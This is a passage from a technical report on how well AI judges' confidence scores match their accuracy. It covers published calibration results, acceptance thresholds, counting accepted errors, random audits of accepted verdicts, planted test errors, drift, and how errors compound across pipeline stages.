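and for this judge it is 0.61, a little better than chance. The Brier score mixes calibration, ranking and accuracy, so it is useful for comparing two confidence methods on the same verdicts but doesn't reveal what is wrong with either. An audit should report the table itself along with the AUROC.

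### Fourteen judges on difficult pairs

Tian and colleagues' JudgeBench results are the most direct evidence that language-model judges are overconfident. The results cover 14 models but include token-probability figures for only eight. The table shows nine of the 14, with accuracy measured in the runs where the judge stated its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, repeated | ECE, token probability |
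|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 14.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

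All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate a current judge would be, but the differences between methods are more informative. Repetition gave a higher ECE than stated confidence for nine of the 14 models, and token probabilities did so for six of the eight. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was the same either way, but its ECE nearly doubled under repetition because it gave the same verdict almost every time, whether or not it was right. If all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 82% when it stated a number and 99% when Tian and colleagues measured how often its repeated verdicts agreed.

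Repetition did help DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output. These models write out long chains of reasoning, and repetition probably helped because the reasoning varies between attempts, so disagreement between the answers reveals some of the doubtful cases. But o3-mini also reasons at length, and its ECE rose slightly.

Assuming again that each judge erred only towards overconfidence, its average stated confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For 13 of the 14 models, this sum is between 82% and 95%, although their accuracies range from 20% to 77%. Weak and strong judges reported similar confidence, so an operator couldn't have used it to tell which judge to trust. The differences in ECE therefore come mostly from differences in accuracy.

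### Why some judges scored below chance

A judge that guesses between two answers should be right half the time. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of the pairs, about 11 standard deviations below half, so bad luck can't explain the result. The most likely explanation is the scoring rule in *JudgeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the pairs. Under this rule, the judge is given each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and is counted wrong if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that guesses at random would score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. Tian and colleagues do not say whether they used this rule. Counting unreadable replies as errors could also have lowered the scores.

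Counting a judge as correct only when it is right in both presentation orders would exaggerate its overconfidence. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on a single reading, reports 80% confidence, and makes its errors independently in the two orders. Its confidence is 10 percentage points too high for a single verdict. But it is right in both orders only 49% of the time, so under this rule its confidence would appear 31 points too high.

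If Tian and colleagues did use this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy on a single reading could be anywhere from 49.7% to 74.9%, depending on how many of its failures were conflicts between the two orders. Its average confidence of about 89% would then be 14 to 39 points too high. Qwen3's gap would be between 0.5 and 12 points, so it could be nearly calibrated on average. Most of the weaker judges would still be overconfident, but by an uncertain amount. An operator whose pipeline asks the judge once should measure accuracy on single verdicts, and one whose pipeline asks in both orders should score each case the way the pipeline does.

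### The TH-Score

Tian and colleagues consider ECE too blunt because it gives no special weight to the confidence levels at which pipelines act. They propose the TH-Score, which uses only the verdicts whose confidence is within a margin ε of 0 or 100, normally 10 points:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage,

where accuracy refers to those verdicts and percentage is their share of the total. A judge gets a high score if many of its verdicts are in these ranges and most of them are right.

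The published TH-Scores don't match this formula. GPT-4.1 had 38.0% of its verdicts in range, with an accuracy of 83.5%, which gives 15.1, but the paper reports 7.55. Nearly all the other scores are also about half of what the formula gives, though this doesn't change the judges' ranking. The paper also reports different scores for some judges in different places. Its main results give Qwen3 17.52 and DeepSeek-R1 14.59, but a later table swaps the two scores, so the TH-Scores don't show which of these two leading judges was better. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are also swapped, and GPT-4.1-mini has 3.29 in one place and 2.71 in the other.

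The printed formula can also give an overconfident judge the higher score. Suppose one judge reports 95 for every verdict and is right 77% of the time. Another reports 95 for only 40% of its verdicts and is right on 95% of those. The first scores 31.0 and the second 22.7, even though 23% of the first judge's high-confidence verdicts are wrong, against 5% of the second's. The score rises with accuracy and coverage but doesn't measure how closely confidence matches accuracy. At the bottom of the scale, it also penalises a judge for being wrong at a confidence of 5, although a calibrated judge should usually be wrong at that confidence.

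The two figures that go into the score are more useful separately. At its usual margin, GPT-4.1 was confident about 133 of the 350 pairs and wrong on 22 of them.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities in newer models

For several years, researchers generally advised using token probabilities where possible, because the confidence that judges stated was too high and too coarse. Hsiao argues that this advice no longer holds for recent commercial models. He or she compares stated confidence with G-Eval, a method that has the judge rate a text on a short scale and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Both were tested on 100 news articles with 17 expert-rated summaries each. On the more subjective criteria, G-Eval performed better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence performed better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rankings based on stated confidence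 also moved closer to the experts' rankings with each newer model, whereas G-Eval's agreement with the experts rose and fell.

This comparison covers only four models from one company, and it measures agreement with human rankings, not calibration. The advantage may also come partly from the prompts, since one asks for a rating and the other asks for a true-or-false answer with a confidence level. The comparison is still good evidence that old advice about confidence needs retesting on each generation of models.

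Hsiao measured calibration in a second experiment, where judges decided whether a source text supported a claim. Hsiao used 300 cases from each of nine datasets and grouped the judges' confidence scores into adaptive bins. The first prompt was plain and included a guide to the confidence scale. The second added a warning that begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations". The third kept the warning and also asked the judge to argue for both answers before deciding.

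| Judge | Plain prompt | With warning | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the largest fall among the newer models, though Hsiao's results table puts it at 9.1% to 3.3% and a calibration plot at 8.9% to 3.8%. The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-5.4, calibration was worse with the debate than with the warning alone. The full prompt lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised the newer models' by 0.7.

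A short warning in a prompt can therefore remove a third or more of the calibration error for most of these judges. However, the warning may lower confidence even when it wasn't too high. This could make calibration worse on routine cases where the judge is already underconfident, so an operator needs to measure calibration before and after adding the warning.

With the plain prompt, newer models were no better calibrated than older ones. The calibration error was 8.0% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 12.7% for GPT-5.4, from 2026. GPT-4o's 8.0% is also far below the 39.3 that Tian and colleagues found for the same model. The two tests differ in format, difficulty and probably in how they count errors, so a calibration figure applies only to the judge, task and prompt used to measure it.

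On 490 pairs of answers, Landesberg compared the judge's stated probability that answer A was better than answer B with the token probability of A. The average error over five bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the stated probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time. When the token probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, and A was better 61% of the time. At the low end, stated probabilities averaged 0.17 and A was better 12% of the time, while token probabilities averaged 0.03 and A was better 31% of the time.

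Landesberg doesn't name the judge in this test. It is almost certainly not GPT-5, the study's main judge, if Hsiao is right that GPT-5 returns no token probabilities. The average error counts every bin equally, even though the middle bins held few of the token probabilities. But token probabilities also had large errors in the outer bins, where most of them fell.

The results of Tian and colleagues, Hsiao and Landesberg all support using the confidence a judge states as a number, at least as a starting point. But none of these papers gives an AUROC for its confidence measures, and in the earlier test of GPT-4-turbo by Jung, Brahman and Choi, token probabilities had a much higher AUROC than stated confidence. Where token probabilities are available, an audit can record both measures from the same call and compare them.

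### Calibration on ordinary questions

Most calibration research tests models on questions they answer themselves. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking them to state the probability that each answer was right. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, and so best, score of 0.103, while five models did worse than guessing. The worst was one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was right 55% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.367.

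Company and release date are poor guides to calibration, since Google had models both tied for first and in last place. The test can't show how well any of these models would perform as a judge. Half the questions asked for details like the fifth word of a chapter in a well-known book or the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day, for which a well-calibrated model would report low confidence. A judge comparing two plausible answers rarely gets such a clear sign that it is guessing.

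Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied what a model's confidence reflects. They asked 20 models, usually before an attempt, whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which questions looked hard but differed in how readily they said they could solve them. After accounting for the models' overall success rates, knowing that one model was confident and another was not barely helped predict which would do better.

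If the same is true of judges, high confidence means a case looks easy to language models in general. It would not help identify cases that look easy but that this judge tends to get wrong. Two confident judges would also provide less independent confirmation than an operator might assume. But a judge usually states its confidence after reaching a verdict, when it has more information than the models in this study had.

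### Why models are overconfident

Part of the cause seems to be post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise evidence that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage, and that training on instructions and human ratings makes their calibration worse even when it makes them more accurate. OpenAI documented this effect in GPT-4. The conversational format adds to the problem, since models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make calibration worse still.

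Scoring rules may also encourage overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores therefore favour models that always give an answer. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

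This explains why models guess, but not fully why they attach high numbers to their guesses. The benchmark ignores the number, so a model could guess and report 20% without losing any points. With no incentive either way, stated confidence probably follows the assured tone of the model's other writing. Hsiao's warning fits this account because it gives the judge no new facts about the case, so part of the error must lie in how the judge expresses its doubt as a number.

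### Why operators have to measure it themselves

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results on many benchmarks, but none included a calibration figure. The review was illustrative, so there may be exceptions. Even a published figure would have limited value, because calibration depends so much on the task and the prompt.

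Independent measurements of the newest judges are also scarce, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows how to collect the data. The study had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older GPT-5 mini judge whether each of 8,750 code changes resolved a software problem and give a probability with each verdict. Tests can then establish which verdicts were right. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 cases, so the main analysis used only the other three judges. Someone auditing a pipeline should record missing replies separately, because dropping them can bias the result if they come mostly from one kind of case.

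An operator can do the same on a smaller scale with cases drawn at random from the pipeline, using the pipeline's prompt and model version. Most of the labelling effort should go to verdicts near and above the planned threshold. If the judge is right on 90 of 100 verdicts there, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could well be 95%. With 360 right out of 400, the margin is about 3 points. Gross overconfidence takes far fewer labels to detect. If only 70 of 100 verdicts at a confidence of 0.95 are right, the operator already knows that the judge's confidence scores can't be used as probabilities.

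## Setting an acceptance threshold and counting the errors it lets through

In the refund example, a review costs $2 and a wrong acceptance costs $40, so the acceptance threshold is 0.95. More generally, if a review costs a fraction c of what a wrong acceptance costs, the threshold should be 1 − c. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a study of methods for repairing confidence scores, uses this rule, which assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

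The rule can be very sensitive to small changes in confidence. With c at 0.10, it accepted 73.0% of a Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems, and every accepted answer had a score between 0.9 and 0.900015. After an adjustment lowered the highest score to 0.899516, the rule sent every answer to review. An operator should therefore check how many verdicts have scores close to a threshold before adopting it.

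### Two ways to count accepted errors

Accepted-error risk is the share of all cases that end as accepted errors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give an example in which a model's confidence is high enough for 10 of 100 answers, and 2 of those 10 are wrong. The error rate among accepted cases is 20%, but the accepted-error risk is only 2%. The two figures are related by

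accepted-error risk = share of cases accepted × error rate among accepted cases.

A customer whose refund depends on one accepted verdict should care about the 20%, while a manager who wants to know how many errors the pipeline adds to its output needs the 2%. An operator should report both, since the 2% can look reassuring only because the pipeline accepts so little. Sun and colleagues limit the accepted-error risk, while *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, so a guarantee of "at most 5%" could mean either.

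Accepted-error risk has the advantage of adding up across stages. Suppose a cheap judge accepts 6,000 of 10,000 cases with 120 errors, and a stronger judge accepts another 2,500 with 100 errors. Those errors are 1.2% and 1.0% of all 10,000 cases, so the total risk is 2.2%. The error rates among accepted cases, 2% and 4%, can't be added this way.

The JEV study by Li and colleagues has enough detail to calculate both figures for a real judge. It includes 1,500 answer pairs in which the worse answer is written more elaborately.

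| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate among accepted | Accepted-error risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 720 | 57 | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 569 | 31 | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 354 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 52 of the 57 accepted errors but halves the number of accepted verdicts. The error rate is highest just above the lowest threshold, between 0.90 and 0.95, where JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 pairs (17%) although its confidence implied an error rate of 5% to 10%. When the better answer was the more elaborate one, the error rate above 0.90 was 1.5%, so the same judge with the same threshold can let through five times as many errors when the cases change.

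### An example with 10,000 verdicts

Suppose a judge returns 10,000 verdicts and the operator accepts the 7,000 with a confidence of at least 0.9. Their average confidence is 0.95, so the operator expects 5% of them, or 350, to be wrong. In fact, 20% of them, or 1,400, are wrong. Reviewers check the other 3,000 verdicts, find 1,200 errors and correct them all.

| | What the operator expects | What happens |
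|---|---|---|
| Accepted verdicts | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy of accepted verdicts | 95% | 80% |
| Accepted errors | 350 | 1,400 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Errors in the final output | 3.5% | 14% |

Even with perfect reviewers, the final error rate is four times what the operator expects. Review removed 1,200 of the judge's 2,600 errors, or 46%, and left 1,400. An operator who expected only 350 to remain would think review had removed 1,200 of 1,550, or 77%.

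The review records don't show this. Suppose the judge's average confidence on the 3,000 escalated cases was 0.60. Reviewers found 60% of those verdicts correct, so an operator who checks calibration on the reviewed cases finds no overall overconfidence. Reviewers also overturned the other 40%, which suggests that the threshold is sending them the right cases. Both observations are correct, but they concern only the escalated cases. Hiring more reviewers for the same 3,000 cases would not correct any of the 1,400 errors in the accepted verdicts.

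### Why the errors stay hidden

The operator has labels only for cases where the judge was unsure, and none for the 7,000 accepted verdicts. These labels are consistent with any final error rate from 0% to 70%. The operator's 3.5% estimate comes entirely from the judge's confidence.

Medical researchers have long had the same problem. Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a substance in the blood. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only when the PSA level is above some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they have little information about how many men below it have cancer. If researchers leave out the unverified patients and calculate a test's accuracy from the rest, the result is distorted. *Verification problems in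 diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) calls this partial verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

Begg and Greenes developed an early correction. They calculated the proportion of verified patients with a given test result who had the disease, and assumed the same proportion among unverified patients with that result. If 1,000 people test negative and 5 of the 100 who have a biopsy turn out to have cancer, the estimate is 50 cancers among the 1,000. This works only if the people who get a biopsy are chosen at random from those with the same result. If doctors chose the 100 because of other symptoms, 50 is probably too high.

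An operator can't apply the correction to the 10,000 verdicts, because the correction needs some verified cases in each group and nobody has checked any accepted verdict. Extrapolating from the escalated cases doesn't solve this, since a judge can be calibrated at 0.6 confidence and overconfident at 0.95.

Economists and computer scientists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a human judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same gap at a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare decision-makers by their "failure rate",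 the number of bad outcomes among released defendants divided by the total number of defendants, which is the same calculation as accepted-error risk.

A person can usually check an AI judge's accepted verdicts later if they are stored, so labels for them are missing mostly because of the cost of checking. A lender has a harder problem, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

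### Accepted errors in a real dataset

Papers on AI judges rarely use either of these terms, but Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) describe the same problem in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*. Payment records often contain garbled merchant names. The judges in their pipeline read such a record and either choose a merchant from about 20 candidates or report that none matches. The pipeline accepts a label when two different models agree and sends the other records to review.

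Huang and colleagues replayed the judges' stored answers to 2,000 cases that experts had already labelled. The pipeline accepted 1,633 labels, of which 51 were wrong. The error rate was therefore 3.1% among accepted labels, and the accepted-error risk, measured across all 2,000 cases, was 2.6%. In 46 of the 51 errors, both judges had missed a merchant that was on the list, and a reviewer would never have seen these cases because the pipeline had accepted the labels. In the 367 cases left for review, at least one judge was right 358 times, so a reviewer would usually have found the correct answer among the judges' suggestions.

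Changing the confidence threshold could not remove those 46. They remained even with the threshold at zero, mostly because both judges had explicitly reported no match. A stricter threshold could even add errors, because this pipeline treats a low-confidence choice of merchant as a report of no match. Raising the threshold for that rule from 0.80 to 0.86 added 64 "no match" labels, 40 of them wrong. An operator should therefore check what the software does with a verdict that falls below the threshold. If the software changes the verdict to a different answer instead of escalating it, a higher threshold may produce more accepted errors.

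Some review plans leave confident verdicts until last. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a judge to decide which formulas in two logic datasets people should recheck. Formulas with a "yes" verdict come last and are reviewed only if there is capacity. In one version of the method, only 84% of these formulas were right on average. Checking the "no" verdicts first finds errors quickly, because just 45% of those formulas were right. But if the reviewers run out of time, about one in six of the formulas they never reach will be wrong.

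### Why complaints can't replace labels

Some operators check escalated cases carefully and count an accepted verdict as right unless someone complains. de Groot and colleagues call the medical version of this differential verification, and illustrate it with a test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who tested negative got a telephone call 7 to 10 days later. The researchers treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that the test needed to rule out fractures.

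Complaints can make a system look either better or much worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose user feedback suggested a quality of 34%, when its true quality was an estimated 83%. The feedback was skewed because people are more likely to respond when something goes wrong.

### Checking a random sample of accepted verdicts

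An audit sample provides the missing labels. The operator draws accepted verdicts at random and asks people to check them without showing them the judge's verdict. If reviewers check 100 of the 7,000 accepted verdicts and find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 20%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of verdicts checked. This gives about 12% to 28%, or between 850 and 1,950 accepted errors. The range is wide, but it excludes the promised 5%. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would produce 20 or more errors in such a sample less than once in a million times.

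The audit also makes the Begg and Greenes calculation possible. Applying the audit's 20% error rate to all 7,000 accepted verdicts gives about 1,400 errors. Reviewers corrected another 1,200, so the judge made about 2,600 errors in 10,000 verdicts, an accuracy of about 74%. The 1,400 uncorrected errors leave a final error rate of about 14%. The calculation's main assumption holds by design because the operator randomly chose which accepted cases to audit.

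For a valid estimate, choosing cases for human review at random matters more than the quality of the judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method that combines judges' scores with human checks. In one simulation, all the judges' scores pointed the wrong way on the same cases, about 8% of the total. The method's estimates were still valid because the human audits were random. Better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed. Reviewers who instead pick accepted cases that look suspicious may find errors faster, but the proportion of errors they find is a poor guide to the error rate among the other accepted verdicts.

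Other language models are a poor replacement for human auditors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check a set of labels, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. In the merchant study, at least one of GPT OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 22 of the 46 shared errors, but all four models were wrong on the other 24. The 22 overstates what a third judge could fix, because it counts every case where either extra model was right, and there would be no way to tell which model was right within the pipeline.

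### How many verdicts to check

Showing that errors are rare takes more checks than showing that they are common. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so after n checks without an error, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 checks without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

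Even a good judge will often fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, reviewers will find no errors in 300 checks only 22% of the time. If they find one error, they need about 475 checks in total to support the same claim. The operator should set the sample size and the rule for extending it before the checks begin, to avoid the temptation to stop as soon as the results look good.

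The rule of three also helps in reading published audits. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in business software, automatically labels statements as grounded in the evidence or not. Two reviewers confirmed all 60 of the "grounded" labels they sampled. The paper rightly notes that this doesn't prove all 18,106 "grounded" labels are correct. By the rule of three, up to 5% of them, or about 900, could be wrong.

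*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, used a language model to screen papers. The model rejected 2,343 records in the second round, and the researchers audited 150 of these rejections. They flagged 9 of the 60 medium-confidence rejections for another look. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was a relevant paper, so they accepted the remaining high-confidence rejections without further review. That may well be reasonable for a literature review, but finding no errors in a sample of 90 is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%.

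A low error rate in a few hundred cases can also be less certain than it seems. *VERA-8B* (2026), which assesses audit risk in US company filings, handled 258 of 310 test cases automatically and made 5 errors, a rate of 1.94% with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 4.5%. The system failed a separate statistical test that its developers require before they certify it for deployment.

### Sampling some verdicts more heavily

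A simple random sample can miss a high error rate in one kind of verdict. In the merchant study, 938 of the accepted labels named a merchant and 695 were "no match". The error rate was 0.5% for labels that named a merchant and 6.6% for "no match" labels. A sample of 100 from all accepted labels would contain about three errors, too few to show that most errors are in the "no match" labels. Huang and colleagues recommend sampling accepted labels, and "no match" labels in particular.

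To do this, an operator draws a random sample from each group and then weights the results by group size. Suppose reviewers check 100 labels that name a merchant and find 1 error, and check 200 "no match" labels and find 13. The estimated error rate among all accepted labels is

(938/1,633) × 1% + (695/1,633) × 6.5% ≈ 3.3%.

Simply dividing 14 errors by 300 checks would give 4.7%, which is too high because the sample contains too many "no match" labels.

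The same method works for bands of confidence, such as 0.90 to 0.95, 0.95 to 0.99, and above 0.99. If the error rate is highest in the lowest band, as it was for JEV, the operator can use the audit to see where a higher threshold would help. If errors are equally common in every band, a higher threshold will reduce the number of accepted verdicts without making them more accurate.

Weighting does not make estimates reliable when errors are rare. The PSA simulation study found that statistical corrections for verification bias were inadequate when a test had few false negatives, which correspond to accepted errors here. If reviewers find only two errors in a large group, finding one more would raise the estimate for that group by half.

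### When the auditors make mistakes

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels add their own uncertainty to an audit. Let e be the true error rate among accepted verdicts, d the share of wrong verdicts that auditors catch, and f the share of right verdicts that they wrongly mark as errors. The audit will then find an error rate of

e × d + (1 − e) × f.

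Suppose auditors catch 90% of wrong verdicts and wrongly reject 2% of right ones. If the true error rate is 20%, they will report 19.6%, which is close enough. If it is 1%, they will report 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Even with a perfect judge, they would report about six errors in 300 checks, so the operator could almost never support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

An operator who knows d and f can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by d − f. To correct measurements of the judge's own accuracy, the paper also assumes that the human and the judge err independently given the correct answer. That assumption fails if both rely on the same faulty information, as when Michigan's fraud investigators used the same averaged wages as the computer. A second reviewer can catch careless mistakes but not mistakes caused by shared faulty information.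 In the business-software benchmark, two reviewers disagreed on 6 of 120 cases and settled them together without seeing the automatic labels.

### Planting known errors

The operator can also test the pipeline with cases known to be wrong, such as refund requests that clearly break the rules, and count how many the judge approves with a confidence above the threshold. The pipeline would escalate the rest. The operator must remove the test cases before the software acts on them, or the company will pay the false refunds.

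Netflix uses such prepared failures to test judges that check short messages explaining why it recommends a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of about 900 messages, 54% of which people had marked as failures. Writing experts deliberately produced some failures that ordinary sampling would not reliably find. Kong and colleagues pay most attention to the share of bad messages that the judge rejects, because users will see the ones it passes.

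Planted errors are most useful for mistakes that are rare but serious. If a certain kind of fraud appears in one accepted case in 2,000, a random audit of 300 cases has only a 14% chance of including one. An operator who plants 50 examples can count how many the judge accepts. The operator also knows the correct answers without relying on the auditors, and can add some planted errors to the audit sample to measure what share the auditors catch, which gives an estimate of d.

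This test can't measure the accepted-error risk by itself. Suppose the judge accepts 15% of planted errors. If 2% of 10,000 live cases are bad in the same way, about 30 will get through, and if 20% are bad, about 300 will. Kong and colleagues similarly note that their test results measure agreement with people on a deliberately difficult mix of messages, not the rate of bad messages on the live service.

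People can also plant only the errors they think of, and invented errors may be more obvious than real ones. A random audit can find unexpected kinds of error if they are common enough to appear in the sample and the auditors recognise them. An operator who accepts verdicts in large numbers therefore needs both tests.

### When the inputs or the judge change

An audit's results apply only to the judge, prompt and mix of cases that produced the sample. Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of the routine claims it accepts and 30% of the claims it accepts about a new product. If claims about the new product make up 5% of accepted claims, the error rate across all accepted claims is 3.4%. If their share grows to 40%, the error rate rises to 13.2%, even though the judge and the threshold haven't changed. *PromptOps* (2026), which proposes a system for maintaining judges, calls a judge's loss of agreement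 with people "judge drift" and notes that it can occur when only the incoming cases change.

Rerunning a fixed set of labelled cases, the remedy from the healthcare review, works well for silent changes to the judge's model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a version of it by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product under evaluation.

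The fixed set contains only old cases, so scores on it stay the same even when the judge fails on new ones. An operator therefore also needs fresh random samples of accepted verdicts. During its tests, Netflix had people rate about 300 new messages a week and used the results to detect drift and update its test set. For a judge with a 5% error rate, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a rise to 7% could easily go unnoticed for several weeks.

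Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An operator who tests a fresh sample each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year when nothing has changed. Li found that the common method of repeating a standard statistical test whenever a new observation arrives gave false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing changed. "Anytime-valid" methods avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks.

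Changes such as a new model version, a new type of case or any edit to the judge's prompt need a new audit immediately, even if no alarm has gone off. *PromptOps* warns that an edit that corrects known failures can introduce errors on cases the judge previously handled well. Until reviewers have checked a new sample, the operator can raise the threshold or send more cases to people, though the latter takes more labour. Raising the threshold is the weaker precaution if the change has also made the judge more confident.

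## Tracing an accepted error through the later stages

An accepted error does its harm in later steps, which usually have less information about the case than the judge had. Suppose a customer gives up on the support chatbot from the earlier example and leaves. The judge wrongly marks the conversation as resolved, with a confidence of 0.96. The acceptance threshold is 0.95, so the software writes "resolved" in the ticket database and discards the confidence score. The entry looks the same as one that a person has checked.

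### What a hand-off does to doubt

In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how to follow a confidence score through a system. Each time a person or program uses the score, they note what it is about, which decision it serves, where it is stored, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. The table lists most of these details for the wrongly resolved conversation.

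| Step | Signal | What it is about | Decision it serves | Where it is kept | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | 0.96 | The judge's verdict | Accept or escalate | Working memory | Acceptance software |
| Closing the ticket | "Resolved" | The customer's problem | Stop work on the case | Ticket database | Ticket software |
| Weekly report | "91% resolved" | The chatbot's quality | Keep or change the chatbot | Dashboard | Product manager |
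| Training | Inclusion in a file | The value of the chatbot's replies as examples | Train the next version | Training data | Training software |

The 0.96 appears only in the first row. After that, the word "resolved" remains, but its meaning changes. In the database it describes a customer's problem, but in the training data it marks the chatbot's replies as worth imitating, though nobody asked the judge whether they were. The origin of the claim also becomes harder to see, because the dashboard's 91% looks like the company's own measurement but only counts one judge's verdicts.

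In an example from Xia and colleagues, each step restates the doubt in a form that the next reader can use. A staff member asks an assistant whether a contractor may have an exception to buy a laptop. The assistant finds little about contractors in the company's policies, so the software warns that the coverage appears incomplete and recommends human review. Repeated cases go into a record for the people who oversee the system. If one program drops the score, as the ticket software did, later reviewers cannot recover it.

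If the judge is overconfident, storing its score of 0.96 next to the verdict passes on a misleading number. An audited error rate would be more useful to the engineer who builds the training set. If an audit had found 20% of accepted verdicts wrong, as in the example with 10,000 verdicts, the engineer should see that figure before treating "resolved" as a fact.

### How errors add up along a chain

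If each of k stages makes an error with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues give the example of three judges that check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. Each judge is right 85% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.85³, or 61%, so the chance of at least one error is 39%.

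| Error rate per stage | One stage | Three stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% |

Li and colleagues recommend at most three stages, and a total error rate below 5% for uses that directly inform care. Three equally accurate judges would each need an error rate of about 1.7% to meet that limit.

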